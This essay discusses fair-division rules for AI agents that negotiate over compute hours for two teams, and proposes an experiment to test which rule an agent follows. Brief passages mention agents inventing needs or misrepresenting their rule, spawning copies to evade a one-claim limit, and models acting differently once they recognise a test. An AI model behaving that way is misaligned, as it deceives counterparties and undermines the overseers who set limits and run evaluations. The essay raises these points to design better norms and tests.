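Needs are harder to check than payments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the non-profit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and had to rely on what health facilities said they needed. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states had asked for more supplies than they needed. Both cases appear in Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*.

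Need floors create this problem even if the claims are on record. Suppose the organisation serves both teams' needs first and divides the rest in proportion to their unmet claims. Team 1 needs 10 hours and team 2 needs 40. Team 1 gets 36.3 hours if its agent reports its need truthfully, and 54 if its agent says it needs 50. The organisation would have to check how long the job takes and whether the team needs to do it at all. Usage records help only with the first check.

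A party that wants no more than it needs has less reason to lie. Salamat and colleagues study a planner who visits recipients one after another and doesn't know how much each needs. Recipients benefit from each unit up to their need, but any extra units are a burden because they have to be stored or thrown away.

The simplest rule in this setting that gives recipients no reason to lie is to give each one what it asks for, up to a fixed cap. A recipient that needs less than the cap gets exactly what it wants, and one that needs more gains nothing by exaggerating. When holding unused supplies is very costly, the planner can sometimes do better by offering only certain amounts, so that a recipient that exaggerates risks receiving far more than it can use.

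CEA is a cap of this kind, with the level set so that the awards use up the estate. If team 1 wants 60 hours and would have to pay for any it left idle, it has no reason to report 120 under CEA. The rule fails in the model of costly claims because the parties in that model always want more. Charging for unused hours could therefore lead teams to report honestly under CEA without having to prove their claims in advance. The cap would still give too few hours to a team that needed much more than an equal share.

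Salamat and colleagues also simulated 1,440 cases with three recipients to see when exaggeration does the most damage. They compared a planner that received honest requests with one that applied the same rule to strategic requests. They measured, roughly, the expected share of need met for the worst-served recipient. Exaggeration lowered this share most when the supply was 40% of expected needs, by 36.4 percentage points on average. At 60%, the loss was 34.0 points.

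Exaggeration does the most harm when supplies are in a middle range, where the planner has enough to reward a large request but too little to do so without hurting someone else. When supplies are scarcer, the planner limits even the largest requests, so exaggeration gains little. When they are plentiful, everyone gets what they need anyway. The cluster's 150 hours are 62.5% of the 240 the teams claim, so if those claims were their true needs, the cluster would be close to the middle range. If the teams need only 90 hours in total, checking their reports matters much less.

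## Which norm should agents follow by default?

An agent needs a default norm when its principal has given no instructions about the split and no contract settles it. A good default must do more than produce awards that look fair, because agents tend to adjust their reports when they benefit from doing so, and a rule is of little use to one agent unless the other accepts it too.

In the original example, team 1 claims 60 of the 150 hours and needs 50, while team 2 claims 180 and needs 40. Five defaults deserve serious consideration:

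| Default | Team 1 | Team 2 | What the agents must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 37.5 | 112.5 | Claims |
| CEA | 60 | 90 | Claims |
| Contested garment (Talmud rule for larger groups) | 30 | 120 | Claims |
| Need floors, then proportional | 54 | 96 | Claims and needs |
| Agree on a rule first | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | What each principal accepts |

### Proportional division

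The case for the proportional rule is mostly practical. People already settle on it when they have to coordinate, and it is the only one of these rules under which an agent never gains by splitting its claim among copies or merging it with someone else's.

The proportional rule also gives the same totals however many times the agents divide. Suppose 75 of the 150 hours become available on Monday and 75 on Thursday, and each team's claim falls by whatever it has already received. Under the proportional rule, the teams still get 37.5 and 112.5 hours in total. The contested garment rule gives them 30 and 45 on Monday, then 15 and 60 on Thursday. Team 1 ends with 45 hours instead of the 30 it would get from a single division, so agents using that rule would also have to argue about when to divide the hours.

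The obvious objection is that 37.5 hours are useless to team 1. A defender can reply that the rule only sets a starting point for trade. Team 2 could lend team 1 the missing 12.5 hours and get more back next week. If it refuses, team 1 can at least exchange its 37.5 hours for future time. This reply works well for teams that share a cluster every week and whose agents remember what they owe. It is much weaker for a party that needs the resource once and has nothing to offer in return, and even team 1 would be bargaining under pressure from its Friday deadline.

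### Constrained equal awards

CEA protects small claimants without anyone having to assess their needs, and in the example it gives team 1 enough to finish its job.

The rule is hard to defend when claims come from payment. Team 2 paid for 180 hours and gets 90, the same as if it had paid for 90. A team that expects shortages every week would therefore have little reason to pay for more than an equal share, and the organisation might end up with a smaller cluster. Teams can also gain by splitting their claims among copies, unless the organisation can limit each principal to one claim.

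A supporter of CEA could reply that many claims do not come from payment. If the organisation assigned the teams their quotas, equal awards do not discourage investment, and the rule prevents a generous quota from crowding out a small one. The source of the claims matters more here than their size, so an agent that knows only that the claims are 60 and 180 cannot tell whether CEA is suitable.

### The contested garment and Talmud rules

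The contested garment rule treats gains and losses alike and ignores any part of a claim that exceeds the estate. With two parties, it also keeps reports honest over the widest range of costs. Another argument for the rule comes from claimants' own choices, since Bouwhuis and colleagues (2026) find that two claimants who choose the rule's parameter themselves end at the contested garment awards.

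A simple procedure of my own illustrates, but does not prove, how such a result can arise within the TAL family. Suppose each team names a value of θ between 0 and 1, and the organisation applies the average. Team 1 does best by naming 1, which pulls the division towards CEA, and team 2 by naming 0, which pulls it towards CEL. The average is 1/2, which gives the contested garment rule, so the teams get 30 and 120 hours.

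The outcome depends on what the organisation averages, though. If it averaged the awards under the two extreme rules instead of the two values of θ, team 1 would get 37.5 hours, halfway between 60 and 15. This happens to be its proportional share. Equal influence over the choice of rule therefore doesn't by itself favour the contested garment rule.

The Talmud rule's main weakness as a default is that it is hard to justify to the people who bear the result. Rashi's argument about concessions does not fit claims that the organisation recognises in full. The rule can also be defended by the properties that single it out, such as self-duality, and language model agents should have no trouble with the formula. But their principals also have to accept the split, and these properties are unlikely to satisfy a team leader who asks why the job failed.

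### Need floors first

Of the four fixed defaults, only serving need floors first takes into account whether a team gets enough to finish its job. Compared with the proportional rule, team 2 loses 16.5 hours of repeat runs, but team 1 can finish its fraud-detection model. Many people would think this a good trade, judging by how much total benefit respondents in the grapefruit survey gave up to meet needs equally.

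However, agents can invent needs, and negotiating agents already present flexible preferences as fixed requirements. Capping each floor at the party's claim limits the harm. If team 1's agent says it needs 60 hours, it gets 60 instead of 54, and if team 2's agent says it needs 100, it gets 100 instead of 96. A more serious problem arises if team 2's agent says it needs 110. The floors then add up to 160 hours, which is more than the cluster can provide, so the agents need another rule for dividing the shortage.

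The best reply is to serve only needs backed by evidence, such as the measured length of similar jobs. This makes exaggeration harder, but it favours established teams over new ones with no record. It also leaves some parties with real needs without a guaranteed minimum, though they would get no less consideration than under the proportional rule, which ignores all needs.

### Agreeing on a rule first

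If a developer built one rule into its agents, they would divide a family's savings the same way as a firm's computing time. The principals usually know more about their relationship than the developer does. On this view, agents should follow their principals' wishes and, where those wishes conflict, agree on a rule before they mention any amounts.

This works best if the agents choose the rule before they know who will benefit. The Vienna students, for example, largely agreed on fair shares before they knew who would have the larger claim. The two teams' agents could choose a rule for the whole year in January, when either team could still have the smaller claim in any given week.

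Once the claims are known, choosing a rule amounts to choosing the awards. Team 1's agent will argue for CEA and team 2's for something closer to CEL, so the 45 hours between those rules are still at stake. In the Alicante experiment, players who could impose their favourite rule nearly always did. Discussing rules still has some value, because each agent has to offer a reason that would also apply if the positions were reversed. An agent that argues for CEA this week will find it awkward to argue against it when its own team has the larger claim.

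The more serious difficulty is that the agents may not agree on a rule. They then need a fallback, which is itself a default norm. Agreeing on a rule first is therefore a good way to begin a negotiation, but it cannot replace the other candidate norms.

### Can the agents check claims and compare needs?

If the claims are on record, the agents can use any of the rules, and the proportional rule is the easiest to explain when the claims come from payment. If each agent can claim whatever it likes without penalty, all the standard rules lead to equal shares. In that case, the agents might as well skip the round of exaggerated claims and start from equal shares, capping each at what the party can use, which amounts to the constrained equal awards (CEA) rule.

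Need floors require evidence of each need and must refer to comparable levels of functioning. Floors of 50 and 40 hours meet the second condition because each is enough to complete one piece of work.

If the agents cannot agree on comparable floors, they can use a common minimum instead. A minimum of 50 hours each, followed by proportional division of the rest, gives the teams 53.6 and 96.4 hours, almost the same as separate floors of 50 and 40. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and 50 works here only because it matches what team 1 requires.

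### Is the agent an arbiter or a party?

An arbiter owes something to every party, so it can put a pressing need ahead of a larger claim without betraying anyone. But when an agent negotiates for team 2, every hour it concedes comes from its own principal. If it gives up 16.5 hours so that team 1 can meet its deadline, it is giving away hours that belong to team 2.

People seem to hold such agents to a standard of fairness. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate 11 ways of dividing £10 between the person in charge of the money and a recipient who had no say. Half of the respondents were told that the person in charge made the decision, and the other half that this person had delegated it to a language model. Respondents could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect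 what they thought others would find appropriate.

Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But respondents rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating fell by 0.21 when the recipient got £4 and by 0.20 for the equal split, when the recipient got £5. The drop for the equal split suggests that people partly object to a model making the decision at all. On average, ratings fell more for splits that favoured the model's principal than for those that favoured the recipient.

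In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer when rejection would leave both sides with nothing. They judged a model that rejected an offer on someone's behalf no more harshly than a person who did the same. They found it more acceptable for a person to reject an offer from a model than one from another person, but the difference was clear only when the offer gave the person rejecting it more than half. Apparently people accept an agent refusing a bad deal on its principal's behalf but are less comfortable with an agent making the offer.

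These results give team 2 reason to doubt that sending an agent will excuse a greedy demand, but they do not show that its agent should propose 75 hours each. The money in the experiments was a windfall, and neither side had a claim to it or a need for it. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people may regard a recipient as less deserving if the other person had to work for the money. A team that paid for the cluster is closer to the position of the person who worked.

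Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat people other than their principals. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but should not represent that party's interests. Anthropic also asks Claude to basically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with, and suggests asking what principles one would want a broader class of agents to follow in the same situation.

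Under this guidance, team 2's agent is not allowed to claim that it needs 180 hours for an experiment that takes 40. It may press for more than 90 hours, because defending team 1's interests is the job of team 1's agent. It is unclear how far "considerate" limits that pressure. Choosing principles for a broader class of agents takes the other side's position into account, but it could justify the proportional rule as easily as need floors.

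OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values and says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A division without instructions is such a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. The other four values are minimising harm, which includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences; honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and does; care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms; and human agency, which means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

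In the example, these values conflict. Faithfulness to team 2's intent is a reason to ask for more hours, but care for those affected is a reason to make sure that team 1 can finish. Social norms are little help, because the divisions people call fair as outsiders often differ from the ones they agree to when bargaining.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary comparing the new text with the old, Mowshowitz (2026) also observes that the five values often conflict. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples teach little about hard cases. An agent dividing scarce hours between two legitimate claims faces such a hard case.

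The Spec is more helpful about who should decide. As Mowshowitz explains, the model should point out consequences its user may have overlooked, but it should not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. If team 2's agent learns that 12.5 more hours would save team 1's job, it should tell team 2 and let the team choose. This is sensible when there is time to ask, but an agent that must answer within seconds, or whose principal is asleep, still needs a default.

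The Spec also has a new note against getting round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If the organisation allows one claim per team, an agent that follows the Spec shouldn't start copies of itself to file more. The models may not always follow the Spec in practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

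### Must agents from different developers coordinate?

Neither developer's values specify a division rule, so two well-behaved agents could have different ideas of fairness. Suppose team 1's agent follows CEA and asks for 60 hours, while team 2's agent follows the proportional rule and asks for 112.5. Both requests are reasonable, but together they exceed the supply by 22.5 hours. If the agents swap rules, team 1's agent asks for 37.5 hours and team 2's asks for 90, leaving 22.5 hours unused.

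Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this kind of conflict normative disagreement. They illustrate it with a game in which two players want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
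| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who wants to maximise the total payoff chooses Bach, which yields 5 rather than 4, while one who wants to maximise the smaller payoff chooses Stravinsky, where it is 2 rather than 1. A player who wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs prefers that both follow the same coin toss, because their expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5 instead of 4. All three principles treat the players impartially, but if player 1 follows the first and player 2 the second, both get nothing.

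The principles disagree because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs were symmetric, say 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial principle would recommend the coin toss. Unequal claims and needs likewise make it hard to divide hours between two teams. If the teams had equal claims and equal needs, all the standard rules would split the hours equally.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning algorithms in four repeated games. Two of the games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually managed it. The other two were asymmetric bargaining games, one of them a repeated version of the concert game. In these, separately trained agents that pursued the same idea of the common good did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that pursued different ideas did much worse.

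In the other bargaining game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They earn the highest total if they always collect the shared coins together, but this benefits one player more. An agent whose norm penalizes inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. Agents whose norm counted only the total classified some of these moves as cheating and retaliated, even though the other agent was following an impartial norm.

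The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. The agent starts with one norm from a set it finds acceptable. If the other agent appears to be following a different norm from that set, it draws again from the set, and it retaliates only against behaviour that fits none of its norms. In the repeated concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common. Cooperation improved significantly even when only one of the two agents was adaptive.

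The two teams' agents could use the same distinction. Team 1's agent could justify a request for 60 hours under CEA or 37.5 under the proportional rule. None of the rules would give team 1 as much as 110 hours, so team 2's agent can treat a request for that amount as a bargaining tactic and refuse to move towards it.

However, an agent that accepts more rules can end up with less for its team. If team 2's agent accepts both CEA and the proportional rule while team 1's accepts only CEA, they settle on CEA, and team 2 gets 90 hours instead of 112.5. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability. Each developer has some reason to make its agents accept fewer rules, but if all developers do so, their agents may have no rule in common.

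An organisation that hosts the agents could make stubbornness less rewarding. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) added a planning agent that observed other learners and gave them extra rewards and punishments. The learners came to cooperate in simple games where they would otherwise probably have defected. In some games they kept cooperating after the planner was switched off, but in others they needed continued incentives. These games had an obvious cooperative outcome, whereas a planner for the cluster would first have to decide which division to reward.

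Stastny and colleagues experimented with small learned policies that knew each other's payoffs. Language model agents usually lack that knowledge, but they can state the rule they are using and give reasons for it, which should make normative disagreement easier to recognise. They can also misrepresent both their rule and their needs. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about the principles for choosing an outcome, but nobody yet knows how well language models would do this when each serves a principal.

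Agents from different developers therefore don't need to share a favourite rule, but their sets of acceptable rules should overlap. When claims are on record, the proportional rule is the best candidate for the shared rule, because it is familiar and because copies and timetables don't affect it. Floors should come first where both sides can check the needs and the supply covers them. An agent could still open with CEA or the contested garment rule if its principal prefers it. If the other side refuses, both agents could fall back on the shared rule. With needs of 50 and 40 hours on record, the teams would then get 54 and 96 hours before Friday.

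## How to test which norm an agent follows

Before relying on agents to follow the same rule, developers would need to know which rules their agents follow. Nobody seems to have run the test proposed below, although most of its parts come from published experiments. It gives agents claims problems in which each rule prescribes a different split, then changes one feature at a time and checks whether the agents' split changes as the rule requires.

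### Choosing the numbers

The running example works well for this test because each candidate rule gives team 1 a different number of the 150 hours, from 15 under CEL to 75 under an equal split. With the same claims but only 120 hours to divide, the proportional and contested garment rules would give the same result. With 100 hours, so would CEA and an equal split.

With two parties, three conditions keep the claims-based rules apart:

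- The smaller claim is less than half the estate. Otherwise an equal split and CEA coincide.
- The larger claim exceeds the estate. Otherwise the contested garment rule and CEL coincide.
- The estate is not exactly half the total claims. Otherwise the proportional and contested garment rules coincide.

A short program can generate hundreds of problems that meet these conditions and compute the awards from the formulas that Zumer and colleagues list. One such problem has 200 hours and claims of 70 and 230. To test the effect of need, we can run it with two different sets of needs:

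| Rule | Teams need 50 and 30 | Teams need 20 and 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CEA | 70 / 130 | 70 / 130 |
| Need floors, then proportional | 60.9 / 139.1 | 28.3 / 171.7 |
| Proportional | 46.7 / 153.3 | 46.7 / 153.3 |
| Contested garment | 35 / 165 | 35 / 165 |
| CEL | 20 / 180 | 20 / 180 |

The team with the smaller claim has the greater need in the first version, and the team with the larger claim has it in the second. An agent that looks only at claims should agree to the same split in both, whichever rule it uses. One that serves needs first should move about 33 hours from team 1 to team 2 in the second version. An agreement on 50 and 150 in the first version is ambiguous, because it is close to the proportional awards but also gives team 1 exactly what it needs. If the agents agree on the same split in the second version, need probably wasn't the reason.

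The contested garment, Talmud and random arrival rules all give the same division when there are two parties, so the test also needs problems with three. With 220 hours and claims of 120, 210 and 330, the Talmud rule gives 60, 80 and 80, random arrival gives 41.7, 86.7 and 91.7, and the proportional rule gives 40, 70 and 110. For three-party problems, it is safer to have a single model divide the hours as an arbiter than to have three agents negotiate, because they may not reach agreement. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents tried to agree on who should do each of five tasks and succeeded in only one of 24 attempts.

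The Mishnah's figures are unsuitable for the test because a model may have memorized the answers. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that a small Qwen model could handle famous games by name. On new, unnamed games, it succeeded 34% of the time with two options per player and 2% with five, even when given four attempts at each game. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, checked for memorization by asking models to recite the instructions of various experiments. The models recited the classic ones perfectly but could not recite those of a lesser-known game. A tester could likewise ask each model to complete the table of the three wives, then compare its answers with its divisions of new estates.

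### The conditions

The test should vary the evidence for each team's need across three conditions. In the verified condition, the organisation publishes how long each team's job takes, based on its usage records. In the asserted condition, each agent knows only its own team's need and can make any claim about it to the other agent, so the tester can also count false statements. In the hidden condition, each agent knows its own team's need but has instructions not to mention it.

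Each model should also take both roles, as an arbiter that sees both claims and as a party that negotiates for one team. An arbiter in the hidden condition receives no information about needs, so it cannot distinguish the two versions of the 200-hour problem, and any difference between its answers must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this comparison of a model with itself a null test. It shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

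Some trials should frame the outcome as a loss, so that the agents share a cut of 100 hours from claims of 70 and 230 instead of dividing 200 hours. An agent that uses the proportional or contested garment rule should reach the same final awards either way, because these rules are self-dual. An agent that prefers equal amounts, up to each team's claim, would give the teams 70 and 130 hours when dividing the supply. When dividing the shortage, it would cut 50 hours from each, leaving them with 20 and 180. Even small changes of wording can matter. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated less when they were told the percentage by which the other player differed from them than when the same information was given as a percentage of similarity.

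Testers should randomize which team has the larger claim, which team the prompt lists first, and which agent speaks first, because no rule depends on these features. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two-player dilemmas set in realistic stories. In games where the players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average. Without random ordering, a tester could conclude that an agent is responding to the size of the claims when it is favoring whichever team comes first.

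Cobben and colleagues also found that stating the payoffs as numbers made most models more self-interested. In the two games with the sharpest conflict of interest, the share of choices that were best for both players together fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Most of the problems should therefore be written as ordinary work messages, with a numbers-only version for comparison. The prompts should also avoid the word "fair" and the names of rules, since such words have associations for models that could affect their answers.

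Copies of one model may agree easily because they reason alike, so the test should also pair different models. In Cobben and colleagues' games, mixed pairs scored six points lower than pairs of the same model, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, in which stronger agents gained more and left weaker ones with less. If a strong model gets 130 hours for team 2 from a weak one, the tester should swap their teams. The split would stay at 70 and 130 if the models shared a norm, but it would change if the strong model had won through skill.

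Finally, delay should hurt both teams equally, and both should get nothing if the talks fail. Otherwise one team may get more hours simply because it loses less by waiting. An equal penalty may itself encourage equal splits, as it seems to have done among the students in Vienna, so the tester should repeat some negotiations with a different outcome for failed talks.

### Scoring the splits

The distance between an agreement and a rule can be measured as the fraction of the estate that would have to change hands to turn one into the other:

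distance = (|x₁ − r₁| + … + |xₙ − rₙ|) / 2E,

where xᵢ is what party i received and rᵢ is what the rule would give it. If the agents agree on 50 and 150 hours, the distance is 3.3/200, or 1.7%, from the proportional rule and 7.5% from the contested garment rule.

A split should count as a match only if it is very close to what a rule prescribes, say within three hours in the 200-hour problem. Choosing the nearest rule would assign every agreement to some rule, even if the agents had picked numbers at random. Even with the three-hour cutoff, some agreements will match by chance. If team 1's share were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 hours, about a third of the agreements would be within three hours of one of the six rules.

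Ordinary haggling can also produce the same division as a rule. Suppose team 1's agent opens with its CEA award of 70 hours, team 2's agent offers the 20 that CEL would give, and they settle halfway, at 45 hours for team 1. This matches the proportional rule. With claims of 50 and 240, the same behaviour gives team 1 27.5 hours, which matches the contested garment rule instead. The tester should therefore use half of the problems to find the rule that best fits an agent and the other half to check it. Recording the opening offers would show how often agents split the difference.

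The tester should count failed talks separately, since treating them as awards of zero would distort the average split. The tester should also count awards that exceed a claim and agreements that hand out more or less than the estate. An equal split of 100 hours each matches a rule but also exceeds a claim, and the results should report both.

The program that reads the agreements also needs checking. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* does report runs of its negotiation over goods A and B, contrary to the earlier description of it. In 30 free-form negotiations between agents running on a small Llama model, the program recorded three failures, but the transcripts showed that two of these were real agreements, one of which lacked the word "ACCEPT". An earlier version of the program had put the success rate at 70%, when the true figure was probably about 97%. Requiring a fixed format for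 the final offer prevents most of these errors, but the tester should still read every negotiation that appears to fail.

### Consistency checks

An agent that follows a rule should also respond correctly when the problem changes in ways that the rule says are irrelevant.

The simplest check is to change the units. If 200 hours becomes 12,000 minutes and the claims and needs are converted too, each team's share should stay the same. *Historical claims problems* calls this property scale invariance. All the rules in the test have it, but models may not. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which all the payoffs were multiplied by a common factor, which varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the game strategically unchanged, yet the gap between a model's highest and lowest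 cooperation rates ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 for Grok 4.20.

The models often moved in opposite directions, so averaging them hid much of the effect, and a tester should report each model's results separately. The largest changes came at the smallest payoffs, which is a reason to avoid fractions of an hour. The Qwen and Grok models also cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told they were cooperative, so we can't assume that a model told to represent team 2 will favour it. A tester can check this by comparing the model's opening demand with the split it chooses as an arbiter.

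The three-party problems can also test consistency in the formal sense. After the model divides 220 hours among claims of 120, 210 and 330, the third party leaves with its award and the model divides the remaining hours again. Under the Talmud rule, 140 hours remain and the other two parties still get 60 and 80. Under random arrival, 128.3 hours remain and the first party's award rises from 41.7 to 60. This change would be a mistake for an agent that follows the Talmud rule but correct for one that follows random arrival, so the tester has to judge each result against the rule that fits the agent best.

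### Stated and accepted norms

A tester could simply ask the model how claims should be divided, but its answer may differ from what it does. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles, with ten paraphrases of each question, and then gave them specific choices to which the principles applied. They measured the gap as

D = |share of specific choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|.

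On questions about equality and fairness, the average gap was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are old, and the questions forced a choice between two answers, but the method suits claims problems well. If a model endorses the proportional rule in nine of ten paraphrases and accepts a proportional split in 40% of its negotiations, the gap D is 0.5. The general questions and the negotiations must be in separate sessions. Otherwise, a model may follow a principle in a negotiation only because it has just stated it.

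A large gap between the rule a negotiating agent states and the division it accepts doesn't prove insincerity. The agent may believe in proportional division but accept less because the other side refused to concede more. Nobody puts pressure on an arbiter, so if the model also departs from its stated rule in the arbiter condition, pressure is a less likely explanation.

The arbiter's choices still have no consequences for it, whereas the twenty models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had to carry out the tasks they chose. A division test could add similar consequences by giving each agent a real program to run and stopping the program when the awarded time ran out. Team 1's agent would then have a practical reason to care whether it got 45 hours or 50.

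### How many runs

Suppose that agents accept the proportional split in 60% of negotiations when needs are hidden and in 40% when needs are verified. The standard formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂, with average p, gives the number of runs required in each condition:

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the bracket is about 1.97 and n is 3.87/0.04, or 97 runs per condition. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% would take about 390 runs per condition. Much smaller tests are common but provide little evidence. In simulations reported in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a guide to auditing the brands that models recommend, tests with five runs per condition detected even a large effect at most 23% of the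 time.

The figure of 97 assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same problem are not, because some problems will produce proportional splits much more often than others. Repeats are needed even when a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero, since *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied from run to run.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs have in common. They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. If each problem is run R times and the correlation between runs of the same problem is ρ, the required number of runs grows by a factor of

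1 + (R − 1)ρ.

The median correlation was 0.744. With five runs per problem, the factor is 3.98, so 97 runs become 386:

| Design | Different problems per condition | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each problem | 97 | 97 |
| Five runs of each problem | 78 | 390 |

Repetition reduces the number of problems needed by 19 but adds 293 runs. That is a poor trade here, because a program can generate new claims problems with almost no effort. Running the 200-hour problem 97 times would be even worse. It would measure the agents' behaviour on that problem accurately, but would provide little more evidence about claims problems in general than a single case. The correlation for negotiations may differ from that for programming, so the tester should begin with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, as Zhou and colleagues advise, and then use the remaining runs on new problems.

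*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) acknowledges that its original calculation mistakenly treated pairs of runs as independent, although the experiment's statistical power depended on the number of tasks, which was only 36. For one model, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 34.9 percentage points, so an observed difference of 27.6 points was inconclusive.

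The full test would be large but feasible. Two sets of needs, three levels of evidence, two roles and two descriptions of the outcome make 24 conditions. Each of the 12 arbiter conditions requires 97 runs per model, or 3,492 runs for three models. The three models form six pairs, counting each model paired with itself, so the 12 negotiation conditions require another 6,984 runs. The total of about 10,500 is similar to the 9,840 negotiations that Liang and Xu ran. With this many conditions, some differences will look significant by chance. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for the number of comparisons if the tester includes all of them, not just the interesting ones.

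### What a pass would show

An agent passes the test for a rule if, on problems the tester did not use to select the rule, its splits match that rule far more often than any other, and if it passes the consistency checks that apply to the rule. Passing would be good evidence that others can predict the agent's behaviour in similar negotiations. It would not show that the agent calculates the rule, since another way of bargaining might produce the same splits across the tested range.

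A pass also applies only to the version and settings tested. Companies may update a model without changing its name, and customers may train it further for special tasks. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice that was partly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If similar training weakened an agent's commitment to need floors, a test with reasoning on might miss it. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the tester should test with reasoning both on and off.

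Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and two teams with neatly stated claims look much like a textbook exercise. Cobben and colleagues found signs that models had recognised the test and adapted to it in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled. This is reassuring, but their method could detect only what the models wrote down. Adding material found in real work, such as old messages and unrelated requests, would make the test harder to recognise.

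Deployed agents also have tools, memories of earlier deals and principals who step in, which can all change how they bargain. An organisation that wants to rely on the result should take past disputes over its own cluster, replace the numbers, and have the agents it intends to use negotiate them under their actual instructions. It should repeat part of the test after every model update. If team 2's agent has stopped accepting need floors, the repeated test can show this before another team misses a Friday deadline.
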